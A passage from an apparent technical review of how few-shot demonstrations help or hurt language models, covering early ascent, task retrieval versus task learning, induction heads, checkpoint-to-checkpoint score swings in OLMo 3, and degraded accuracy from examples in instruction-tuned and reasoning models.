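| 1 | 82% | −0.95 | −0.60 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 96% | −0.82 | −0.75 | 3.05 |
| 40 | almost 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The error is largest with four demonstrations and doesn't fall below its zero-shot value until there are 15. The model never identifies the task as belonging to group A, because each new input adds 1 in favour of group B, while the labels can add at most 20 in total in favour of group A. The error eventually falls because the model learns a better slope within group B, even though that is the wrong group.

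Lin and Lee prove that early ascent must occur at some number of demonstrations if relying entirely on the most misleading group gives a larger error than the zero-shot prediction, and if the tasks within each group are similar enough. The first condition holds here, since a slope of −1 would give a squared error of 4, compared with 2.14 for the zero-shot estimate. In Lin and Lee's own example, the tasks within each group are more similar, and task retrieval dominates up to about 32 demonstrations.

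The same calculation shows that a few-shot score can separate models by how readily their estimates move away from familiar tasks. A second model that differs only in having a slope variance of 0.01 within each group has the same zero-shot error as the first. After 40 demonstrations, however, it still estimates a slope of −0.82, and its squared error is 3.31, compared with 1.00 for the first model.

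### Evidence from random labels

The two-group example assumes that inputs influence the model even when the labels point the other way. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much labels matter in six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They used two scoring methods for each model, up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and normally 16 demonstrations per prompt.

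Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. On a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time, so these demonstrations still contained some information about the rule. But when they used only wrong labels, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement over zero-shot in three of the four cases they highlight. In the fourth, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

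Changing the inputs often lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced them with random sentences from unrelated text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most settings. With one of the scoring methods, GPT-J's multiple-choice accuracy fell significantly below its zero-shot level. Inputs can therefore make demonstrations worse than none, as Lin and Lee's explanation requires. However, early ascent involves ordinary inputs from the task itself, and these experiments can't confirm a one-shot dip because their smallest few-shot prompts had four demonstrations.

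In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated the two modes by comparing three kinds of label on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models.

| Labels in the demonstrations | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| Correct, such as "positive" | Task retrieval and task learning |
| Random, but from the usual list | Task retrieval |
| Correct, but replaced by arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols | Task learning |

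With random labels, accuracy was above chance but hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about ten points with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, large models improved with more demonstrations, while small ones stayed roughly flat. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with arbitrary labels as with the correct ones.

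*MatheMagic* (2025) found a similar difference between model sizes with up to 512 examples of invented arithmetic rules, such as swapping addition and multiplication. Overall, scores improved with more examples, but Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters failed to learn the rules.

If recovery from a dip requires task learning, small models should recover less often. GPT-3's LAMBADA scores fit this, since the models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters did not recover with 15 demonstrations. But language models already know how to predict a missing word, so the larger models may simply have become better at recognising the fill-in-the-blank format, which would be task retrieval. The results Pan and colleagues describe are for prompts with 8 to 32 demonstrations, so they don't show how the first demonstration affects accuracy.

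Lin and Lee's theory also led to a new prediction that demonstrations with misleading labels should help at first by identifying a familiar task, then do harm once the model starts learning from the labels. Lin and Lee tested this by giving GPT-4 addition problems whose answers followed an altered rule. The table shows how often its answers fitted each rule.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary addition | Altered rule |
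|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

GPT-4 first recognised addition and then learned the altered rule. Lin and Lee also extended the random-label experiments beyond 32 demonstrations, using newer models with longer context windows, and error rates eventually rose. Earlier experiments had produced flat curves because they used too few demonstrations to show this. These results are the best evidence for the two modes, because the theory predicted them in advance. They don't demonstrate early ascent, though. GPT-4's score on the altered rule started at zero, so it could not fall.

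### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

In a normal benchmark the labels are correct, so a dip has to come from correct demonstrations. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* with SST-2, the film-review task. They edited the reviews in the demonstrations to reverse their meaning, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" before praise for a film, and changed the labels to match, so every edited demonstration was still correct. They did not edit the test reviews.

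Llama 2 7B scored 96.4% with 32 ordinary reviews as demonstrations and 56.9% with 32 edited ones. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, but the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. Eight ordinary reviews were enough to prevent most of the loss, since Llama 2 7B still scored 88.2% when the other 24 of the 32 were edited and placed at random among them.

Qiu and colleagues included an instruction naming the task with every demonstration and with the test review. As a control, they also replaced the inputs with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, and accuracy fell only slightly. The models therefore had probably not lost track of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the many edited reviews led the models to treat reversed meanings as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary reviews.

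Even unedited demonstrations sometimes lowered accuracy. On the hardest level of ProverQA, a test of logical reasoning, adding eight demonstrations lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 87.3% to 85.9% and Qwen3.5 9B's from 73.3% to 71.5%. These drops were small, and the other six models in the comparison improved, one by 18 points. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 53.0% to 57.8% with unedited demonstrations but fell to 51.9% when the researchers added irrelevant facts to all eight and shuffled their premises.

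This is good evidence that a correct demonstration can mislead a model, but Qiu and colleagues varied the share of edited demonstrations, not the total number, so they did not test whether accuracy would recover with more. Their results also fit the idea of retrieving the wrong task only loosely, since these models could already do the task and seem to have applied the wrong version of it. If any misleading pattern can count as a task, Lin and Lee's explanation becomes harder to refute.

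### Where the premises are unrealistic

Lin and Lee acknowledge two simplifications: their demonstrations contain no label noise, and their tasks are linear relationships between numbers, while language tasks involve words and complicated rules. In further experiments, they tested non-linear relationships, noisy labels and the prediction of discrete tokens.

The assumption that the model is a perfect Bayesian predictor is a larger concern. If such a predictor gives an answer a probability of 60%, the probability it gives after one more demonstration, averaged over everything that demonstration might contain, must also be 60%. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate it, and tests task by task whether a model's predictions are Bayesian.

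The assumption works better for small networks trained on artificial tasks than for large language models. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), such networks even made the same mistakes as a Bayesian predictor. Some had learned in training that a task description in the prompt is always relevant. When the researchers made the descriptions less reliable, including a description raised these networks' error in prompts with six or more demonstrations. A Bayesian predictor that also assumed descriptions were always relevant began to do worse at six demonstrations too.

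Accuracy does not always recover. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports models whose accuracy falls as demonstrations are added, in the worst cases to below chance. The severity depended on how a model was trained, not on its size. Lin and Lee's model would predict recovery with enough demonstrations, but it sets no upper limit on how many are needed.

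### Can the account predict which benchmarks will dip?

Predicting a dip with Lin and Lee's model requires knowing which groups of tasks a language model learned, how common each was and how closely the benchmark's inputs resemble each group. Nobody has measured these for GPT-3 and LAMBADA, and the predictions are sensitive to them. In the worked example, reducing the label variance from 4 to 1 removes the early dip, because the first demonstration moves the estimated slope from −0.46 to 0.01. The estimate climbs to 0.55 with five demonstrations, falls to 0.19 with 13 and then rises again. Lin and Lee's model can therefore produce an early dip, a later one or, with other settings, none.

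So far, researchers have mostly applied the explanation after seeing a dip. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) used demonstrations to help a language model predict which students would drop out of online courses. Performance fell slightly with one example per category, then rose to an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.89 with three and 0.90 with five, compared with 0.84 with none. It fell again with 10 and 20. The paper attributes the first drop to task retrieval and suggests that longer prompts may have caused the second, but it tests neither explanation.

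GPT-3's scores show how hard it would be to predict whether an example will lower accuracy. With one demonstration, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.7% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, but fell from 78.9% to 78.1% on HellaSwag, which also asks for a plausible ending. The account gives no reason to expect this difference between the two tasks.

*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) offers a possible independent check of the account. It gives a model one demonstration and looks for signs that the label brings up a word for the task, such as "capital" for "Germany" and "Berlin". Models passed this check on some datasets and failed it on others, and on SST-2 the word "sentiment" did not clearly appear. It would support the account if the datasets that fail were also the ones with one-shot dips.

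Evaluators can also look for signs of other causes, since several could produce the same dip.

| Possible cause | What an evaluator should find |
|---|---|
| The model retrieves the wrong task | Wrong answers would suit a different task, and inputs that look less like that task reduce the dip |
| The joins between demonstrations are distracting | More natural joins reduce the dip, even with the same demonstrations |
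| The one-shot prompt uses a new format | A zero-shot prompt in the same format also scores lower |
| The model copies the demonstration's label | Wrong answers repeat that label, and changing the label changes them |

On LAMBADA, the format is the simplest cause to check, and on one-shot StrategyQA it is label copying.

A model can also recognise the task but solve one of the demonstrations instead of the test problem. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) measures how often this happens. In settings where prompts with demonstrations already did worse than prompts without them, replacing random demonstrations with ones retrieved from the training data lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Solving a demonstration and choosing the wrong task both lower the score, so the only way to tell them apart is to read the wrong answers.

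Any of these causes may change during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task retrieval and task learning compete during training, and that in-context learning is worse when the competition is stronger. If adding one demonstration lowers accuracy at an early checkpoint, it may therefore not do so at a later one.

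## Why few-shot behaviour can change abruptly between checkpoints

If the way a model uses demonstrations changes during training, the same prompt can produce very different scores at two checkpoints, even when the model's knowledge has hardly changed. The clearest cases come from prompts that a model can continue either by working out the answer or by extending a pattern in the earlier answers.

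### Induction heads and copying

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the prompt and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. This mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers.

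1. The first head adds information to each token about the token before it.
2. The second, the induction head itself, uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier A. It then raises the probability of that token, which is B.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. At the end of a few-shot prompt, copying what followed the previous "Answer:" produces an answer in the right format, but that answer is correct only if the test question has the same answer as the demonstration.

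Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed early, during a short period in which the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling these heads in small models removed much of that ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also link induction heads forming to a sudden drop in training loss, but in small models trained on artificial data.

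Few-shot accuracy seems to depend more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes these as attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task shown by the demonstrations. Only some of them are also induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled each kind in 12 language models with up to seven billion parameters. Accuracy fell much further when they disabled the function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that did not also carry function vectors reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

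In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads began as induction heads. Models can therefore copy from a prompt well before they have fully developed the mechanism that matters most for few-shot accuracy.

### An 81-point swing in OLMo 3

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues built tests in which following an easy pattern gives the wrong answer. They ran these tests on checkpoints of four open models, OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. In three of the tests, the answers in the few-shot examples follow a pattern.

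| Test | Demonstrations | Test question | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 24 to 100 texts with swapped labels, such as praise labelled Negative | A favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | 4 to 64 problems with the same answer, such as equations that all give 83 | 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | 10 to 32 problems whose answers form a sequence, such as 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32 | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |

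In the flipped-label test, the model's training favours the wrong answer, so task retrieval and task learning lead to different answers. In the other two tests, the answers shown in the demonstrations favour the wrong one.

The largest reported swing was on the arithmetic version of the successive-answer test, which Wen and colleagues call "answer+1". OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The checkpoints were 20 billion tokens apart, less than 1% of the training up to that point.

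The test compares the probabilities the model gives to the correct answer and the tempting one. A model that had forgotten arithmetic and had no preference between the two would score about 50%, so a score of 0% means the model consistently gave a higher probability to the tempting answer, which follows the pattern. Neither sampling error nor one unlucky set of demonstrations can explain the swing, because the 81% score has a standard error of about 1.8 points on the test's 494 questions, and each score is an average over four random draws of demonstrations.

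Wen and colleagues call these changes "mode-hopping" and found them in both model families. The smaller models often kept following the pattern. On a letter-counting test with repeated answers, for example, OLMo 3 7B scored near 0% throughout training. The larger models solved the problems more often but could suddenly stop solving them.

Such changes can also happen without demonstrations. Wen and colleagues also used zero-shot puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it actually costs 5 cents. OLMo 3 32B switched back and forth between the tempting and correct answers on these puzzles too, so removing the demonstrations from a benchmark would not guarantee steady scores.

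### Three controls

Accuracy can exaggerate small changes. If a model gave the correct answer a 51% probability on every two-choice question at one checkpoint and 49% at the next, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 0%. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the difference between the two answers' probabilities (sometimes called soft probabilities), and found that this difference swung as well.

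A second control tested whether the model was so unstable that any training step could sharply change its behaviour. Wen and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 32B checkpoint for one more step on randomly chosen text, trying different batch sizes and learning rates. The probabilities hardly changed. This rules out large jumps from one step to the next, but the 20 billion tokens between the two checkpoints cover many steps, so the change could still have been gradual.

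The third control averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints. This should cancel movement around a stable average, but it reduced the swings without eliminating them.

These controls make ordinary noise an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that one mechanism replaced another. Every question in the test has the same pattern, so a change in how strongly the model follows it affects all the questions together. Suppose the log odds of the correct answer over the tempting one are normally distributed across questions, with a standard deviation of 1. An accuracy of 81% requires a mean of about 0.9, and a score of zero on 494 questions requires a mean of roughly −3. A shift of about 4 in the mean would explain the whole swing. That shift is large, multiplying the odds by about 50, but both mechanisms could have been active at all three checkpoints.

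Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the training text in each period determines which one dominates. To test the role of the data, they continued training an OLMo 3 32B checkpoint on three selections of text. With randomly chosen text, its "answer+1" score kept fluctuating. With text from periods of the original run that had favoured either copying or solving, its behaviour settled in that direction.

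This experiment used one checkpoint and one test, and it does not measure capacity. The original training text was also in random order, so any two stretches of 20 billion tokens should be very similar. Under this explanation, it is not obvious why one stretch would favour copying so strongly and the next would undo the effect.

### Ordinary few-shot scores stayed stable

Wen and colleagues also ran few-shot tests on ten ordinary datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and general knowledge. Scores stayed stable across checkpoints for both OLMo 3 and Apertus. Accuracy was steady and high even on the datasets from the flipped-label test when the demonstrations had their correct labels. Developers normally use benchmarks with correct labels and no deliberate pattern, and there is little sign that few-shot scores on these benchmarks collapse and recover as they did in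 the 81-point swing.

Even stable few-shot scores vary somewhat between checkpoints. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, evaluated Japanese-developed models with four demonstrations throughout training. Over the last 20% of checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of scores ranged from 0.5 points for mathematical reasoning to 2.9 for multiple-choice questions. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduced the variation in most categories. The study does not link this variation to copying.

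The hopping also differed between datasets. With flipped labels, OLMo 3's scores on SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews, had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints. The correlation between sentiment and topic datasets was close to zero. A checkpoint that follows a pattern on one task may therefore fail to follow it on another, and an average over many benchmarks would hide much of the hopping.

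Checkpoints with steady benchmark scores may still differ in ways that matter after further training. Wen and colleagues picked one OLMo 3 32B checkpoint that did well across their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same additional training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint was still the best when they tried some neighbouring ones. Because they chose the pair for its extreme results, the experiment does not show how well the tests would predict differences between typical checkpoints.

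### How often real demonstrations form a pattern

Real demonstrations can form a pattern by chance, especially when there are few possible labels. The table shows how often five randomly drawn demonstrations would repeat a label if all labels were equally common.

| Pattern | Two labels | Four labels |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels are the same | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| At least four are the same | 37.5% | 6.25% |

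When a new checkpoint uses demonstrations differently, the effect on its benchmark score depends on whether every question gets the same demonstrations. Suppose a model scores 90% on a balanced yes-or-no benchmark by solving the questions, but a later checkpoint stops solving them when all five demonstrations have the same label and answers with that label instead. If the evaluator draws new demonstrations for each question, one prompt in 16 will have five matching labels. Accuracy on those prompts falls from 90% to 50%, which lowers the overall score by 2.5 points. If the evaluator uses one fixed set, there is a 15 in 16 chance that the score stays the same and a 1 in 16 chance that it drops by 40 points.

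Answers in the cloze formulation are phrases that rarely repeat, so a model has fewer accidental patterns to copy on tasks like ARC. Label copying may also explain the one-shot reversal on StrategyQA, although nobody has checked whether copying changed in those models.

### Slower changes in how models use a prompt

The switch from copying to solving can also happen long before accuracy improves. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented words. One prompt defines the ending "or" as big, "um" as one and "nak" as many. It shows "big one zud" translated as "zud-or-um", then asks for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

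Yang and colleagues blocked the model's access to different parts of the prompt to see which ones affected its choice. In OLMo 2 7B, the copied ending had more influence than the word "many" at 336 billion training tokens, but "many" had more influence by 630 billion. Accuracy with four options did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed this earlier change in how the model used the prompt.

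The change sometimes reversed. OLMo 2 13B briefly went back to relying more on the copied ending, and an older 7B OLMo model switched several times. These results support the idea that models can move back and forth between copying and solving, but they come from a single artificial task.

A model can change internally without changing its behaviour. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads in three language models with about one billion active parameters. The models could copy repeated sequences early in training and kept this ability, but the heads responsible changed. Of all the heads in the first or final set, only about a third were in both.

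Wang and colleagues measured the competition between task retrieval and task learning in ordinary language models, including Pythia, OLMo and Amber. They tested each checkpoint on 16 classification datasets with 16 demonstrations. Like Pan and colleagues, they used random and arbitrary labels to separate the two abilities. They counted a change from one checkpoint to the next as competition if accuracy rose by more than one percentage point with one kind of label and fell by more than one point with the other.

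The two scores moved in opposite directions in 6 of 16 intervals for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, and in 9 of 16 for MiniCPM-2B. These counts are weak evidence of competition, because two unrelated scores that rise and fall at random would also do this about half the time. The average intensity of competition correlated at −0.59 with the final model's few-shot accuracy. Even if that correlation covers all 11 models in the study, it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

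Wang and colleagues also combined the predictions of two Pythia-1B checkpoints, one chosen for task retrieval and the other for task learning. Average accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 44.6% for the ordinary model. This suggests that the two abilities peak at different times, but most of the gain did not depend on finding the checkpoint where each ability was strongest, because combining two randomly chosen checkpoints gave 52.7%.

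### In-context learning that appears and fades

In small models trained on artificial data, in-context learning can appear and then fade. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer models on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by one to classify. The model could find the answer by matching the last character to an earlier one in the sequence, or by memorising which label always went with that character.

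Singh and colleagues measured in-context learning alone by replacing the usual labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence, so that memorised labels were useless. Accuracy rose above chance and then gradually fell, while the training loss kept improving. Most of their runs lasted 50 million training steps, whereas an earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000, too soon to see the decline.

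Making the models deeper did not prevent the decline. Using more kinds of character delayed it, as did making some kinds much more common than others. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. Natural language also has many different words, most of them rare. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be why nobody had reported the same decline in large language models, though they did not test any.

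Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in an even smaller model with two layers. Its final strategy combined memorization and copying. The model had memorized which label belonged to each character, but it could use this association only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The induction heads in the second layer remained part of the new strategy, while the heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

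The two strategies compete for the first layer but share the second, which helps in-context learning appear. When the training data allowed only in-context learning, the model learned it much more slowly. In-context learning also lasted when the matching character in the prompt was an exact copy of the one to classify, rather than another drawing of it. This held in the larger 12-layer models too.

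In both studies, in-context learning declined slowly and did not return by itself, so this kind of decline is a poor explanation for OLMo 3's score on "answer+1", which recovered completely within 20 billion tokens.

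## When examples stop helping instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers usually train a base model further on instructions paired with good responses to make an instruction-tuned model. They may then use reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before answering. Both kinds of model can answer questions without examples, so they need examples less than base models do, and examples sometimes lower their scores.

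### What an instruction can replace

An instruction can tell a tuned model to answer the question in a particular format. Lambert reproduces the MMLU prompt for Tülu 3, an open instruction-tuned model. The prompt has no demonstrations, but it states twice that the response must end with "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter.

An instruction can list the label names, but it is harder to explain where one label ends and the next begins. A model may know what business news and technology news are without knowing which label a dataset's annotators gave to a story about a software company's profits. Demonstrations can show how the annotators decided such cases. However, they can also bias a model toward certain labels or lead it to copy reasoning that is worse than its own.

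### Five tuned models on AG News

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five tuned models sort 200 articles from the AG News dataset into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. Every prompt listed the four labels and asked for only the category name. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the four classes' F1 scores.

| Model | 0 shots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
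|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The ranking depends heavily on the number of demonstrations. Llama 3.3 70B ranks first of the five models with no demonstrations and last with two. Llama 3.1 8B ranks last with no demonstrations and second with one.

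Dwivedi and Soni conclude that Llama 3.1 8B can recognise the topics but needs an example of the format. They suggest that a few examples lead Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the examples instead of simply labelling the article, and that more examples partly restore its short answers, but they did not test this explanation.

### An extraction error that looked like a shot effect

Llama 3.3 70B originally scored much lower because the program that extracts the answers often found no label in the model's response. Dwivedi and Soni noticed this and wrote a second program.

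| Shots | Responses with no label found, first program | F1, first program | F1, second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

With the first program, the model seemed to do worst at five shots, where it now scores 0.785. The extraction error made the drop look larger and changed which number of shots appeared to give the lowest score.

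The published explanation of the error doesn't fit the published code. Dwivedi and Soni say that the first program failed when the model put its label at the end of a long sentence, and they quote a response that ends with "World". But the code they print searches for each label anywhere in the response, so it would have found "World". The quoted response is also about 24 tokens long, although they limited responses to 20 tokens. The response would have stopped before the label, and neither program could have read it.

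As printed, the second program improves on the first mainly by accepting other ways of writing "Science/Technology". That could explain a 76% failure rate only if the model had put about three quarters of the articles in that class, which contains only a quarter of them. In that case, its corrected score could not have been 0.785, so the original experiment probably used a stricter program than the one in the paper.

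Similar errors may affect the other Llama models. The results table marks only Llama 3.3 70B's scores as corrected, and the paper gives no failure rates for Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 4 Scout. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that Llama 3.1 8B gave malformed answers at eight shots because the prompt overwhelmed its context capacity. Malformed answers are plausible, but eight short news items take up very little of the model's 128,000-token context window.

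Counting malformed answers separately makes such results easier to interpret. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* does this for models that take images as well as text. In three models that gave no malformed answers, the first demonstration caused 86% to 100% of the total drop in accuracy. In two others, it caused at most 2% of the drop, and accuracy then declined gradually as more answers became malformed.

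### Which examples, or how many?

Testing 200 articles is enough to detect the largest changes. The 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.3 70B is 0.864 to 0.945 with no demonstrations and 0.574 to 0.694 with two. The best gains for Gemini Flash Lite (0.036) and GPT-4o-mini (0.052) are not statistically significant. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

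These intervals don't account for the choice of examples. Each shot count used one fixed set, so an unlucky pair could have caused the low score at two shots. Llama 4 Scout's scores rise and fall as the shot count increases, which also suggests that the particular examples matter.

The mix of classes also changes with the shot count. Prompts with one, two or three demonstrations cannot show all four classes, and Dwivedi and Soni did not test prompts with four. If a model used only the two labels shown in a two-shot prompt, the other two classes would each have an F1 of zero, so its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.635 at two shots, so it must have used at least one of the missing labels, but it may have used them too rarely.

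The model still scored about 0.12 below its zero-shot level at five and eight shots. Missing classes can't explain this, because a balanced prompt of either size can show every class. But Dwivedi and Soni sorted the demonstrations by class, so a balanced eight-shot prompt ends with two examples of the same label, and recency bias could make the model favour that label. Per-class scores for each shot count would help check this, but the paper only gives averages over all shot counts. A better test would average results over several label-balanced sets of examples, as Wang and colleagues did for vision-language models.

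### Worked solutions on GSM8K and MATH

Errors in extracting answers have also made demonstrations look more useful than they are. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command. But common evaluation programs for GSM8K take the last number in the response, even if it is outside the box. If a model boxed 18 and then added that a week has 7 days, the program would record 7.

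The demonstrations ended with "So the answer is" and a number, a layout the program could read. With the original program, eight demonstrations gave higher scores than none. When Cheng and colleagues read the zero-shot answers from the box, the zero-shot scores were the highest. That comparison corrected only the zero-shot scores. They then corrected the few-shot scores as well and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples. In most cases, the examples still gave no improvement or lowered the score.

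Cheng and colleagues also replaced parts of the demonstrations with "xxx". Demonstrations that kept only the phrase introducing the answer still helped under the original program. When that phrase was replaced too, accuracy fell back to the uncorrected zero-shot level. These models had mostly been learning the answer format from the demonstrations.

Some weaker models did benefit from the worked solutions. Llama 3.2 1B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, improved significantly even with corrected extraction. Solutions written by stronger models were generally better demonstrations than the traditional ones, and in a few settings they gave Qwen2.5 models higher scores than zero-shot prompts did.

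Cheng and colleagues' error counts suggest that examples still affect strong models' answers, although the paper concludes that these models tend to ignore them. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 91 questions wrong both with and without eight examples, 92 wrong only without them, and 91 wrong only with them. The examples changed whether the answer was correct on 183 of 1,319 questions, or 14%, but hardly changed the number of correct answers. With that many changes, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the comparison could easily miss a small real benefit or harm.

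### Examples for reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning. The paper states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and advises users to describe the problem and the output format without examples. It doesn't give scores with and without examples to support this, and its results include a three-shot score on DROP, a reading test.

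Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *From Harm to Help*. They tested five reasoning models on GPQA and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a large collection and added them to the prompt with full, high-quality reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and adding more examples lowered it further.

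| Test | Drop with one example | Drop with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6 to 16 points | up to 35 points |
| GPQA | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the smallest drops amount to about two problems. The consistency of the drops across models and tests is more convincing than any single drop.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to models copying steps from an example because its wording resembles the question, or failing to adapt its method. In one case, the example ruled out choosing two neighbouring items. The test question allowed two people to sit next to each other but did not allow anyone to have a neighbour on both sides. The model wrongly applied the example's stricter rule.

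Another of their examples is less convincing. The test question concerns eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. Wang and colleagues criticise the model for taking from an example the idea that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. The model may have copied this step, but the step is correct. Divisibility by 11 requires the difference between the two sums to be a multiple of 11, and because all the digits together add up to 36, the difference must also be even. It must therefore be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require four of the digits to add up to 29, but the four largest add up to only 26.

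The retrieved examples did contain useful information. Wang and colleagues had models compare the example with the question, write down which ideas carried over, and then solve the question without seeing the example's solution. This took more computation but raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%. The result suggests that the way a model receives an example can matter as much as the example's content.

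### Examples that show where to draw boundaries

DeepSeek-R1 itself can benefit from many examples on a different kind of task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. Examples can show where the dataset separates one level from the next, which a model cannot tell from the review alone.

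Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, asked five open models to assign texts to reading levels, such as school grades, in three English collections and one Slovenian one. They measured separately whether the models ranked the texts correctly from easy to hard, using Spearman's correlation, and whether the models assigned the exact level, using F1. Their shot count is the number of examples per level, so "one-shot" means three examples in the collection with three levels and 13 in the one with 13.

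On Newsela, a collection of news articles rewritten for different school grades, Qwen3.5-9B answered without reasoning first. With no examples, its rank correlation was 0.679 and its F1 score was 0.033. Three examples per level left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.681 but raised F1 to 0.185. The model could already rank the texts by difficulty, and the examples helped it match that ranking to the grades.

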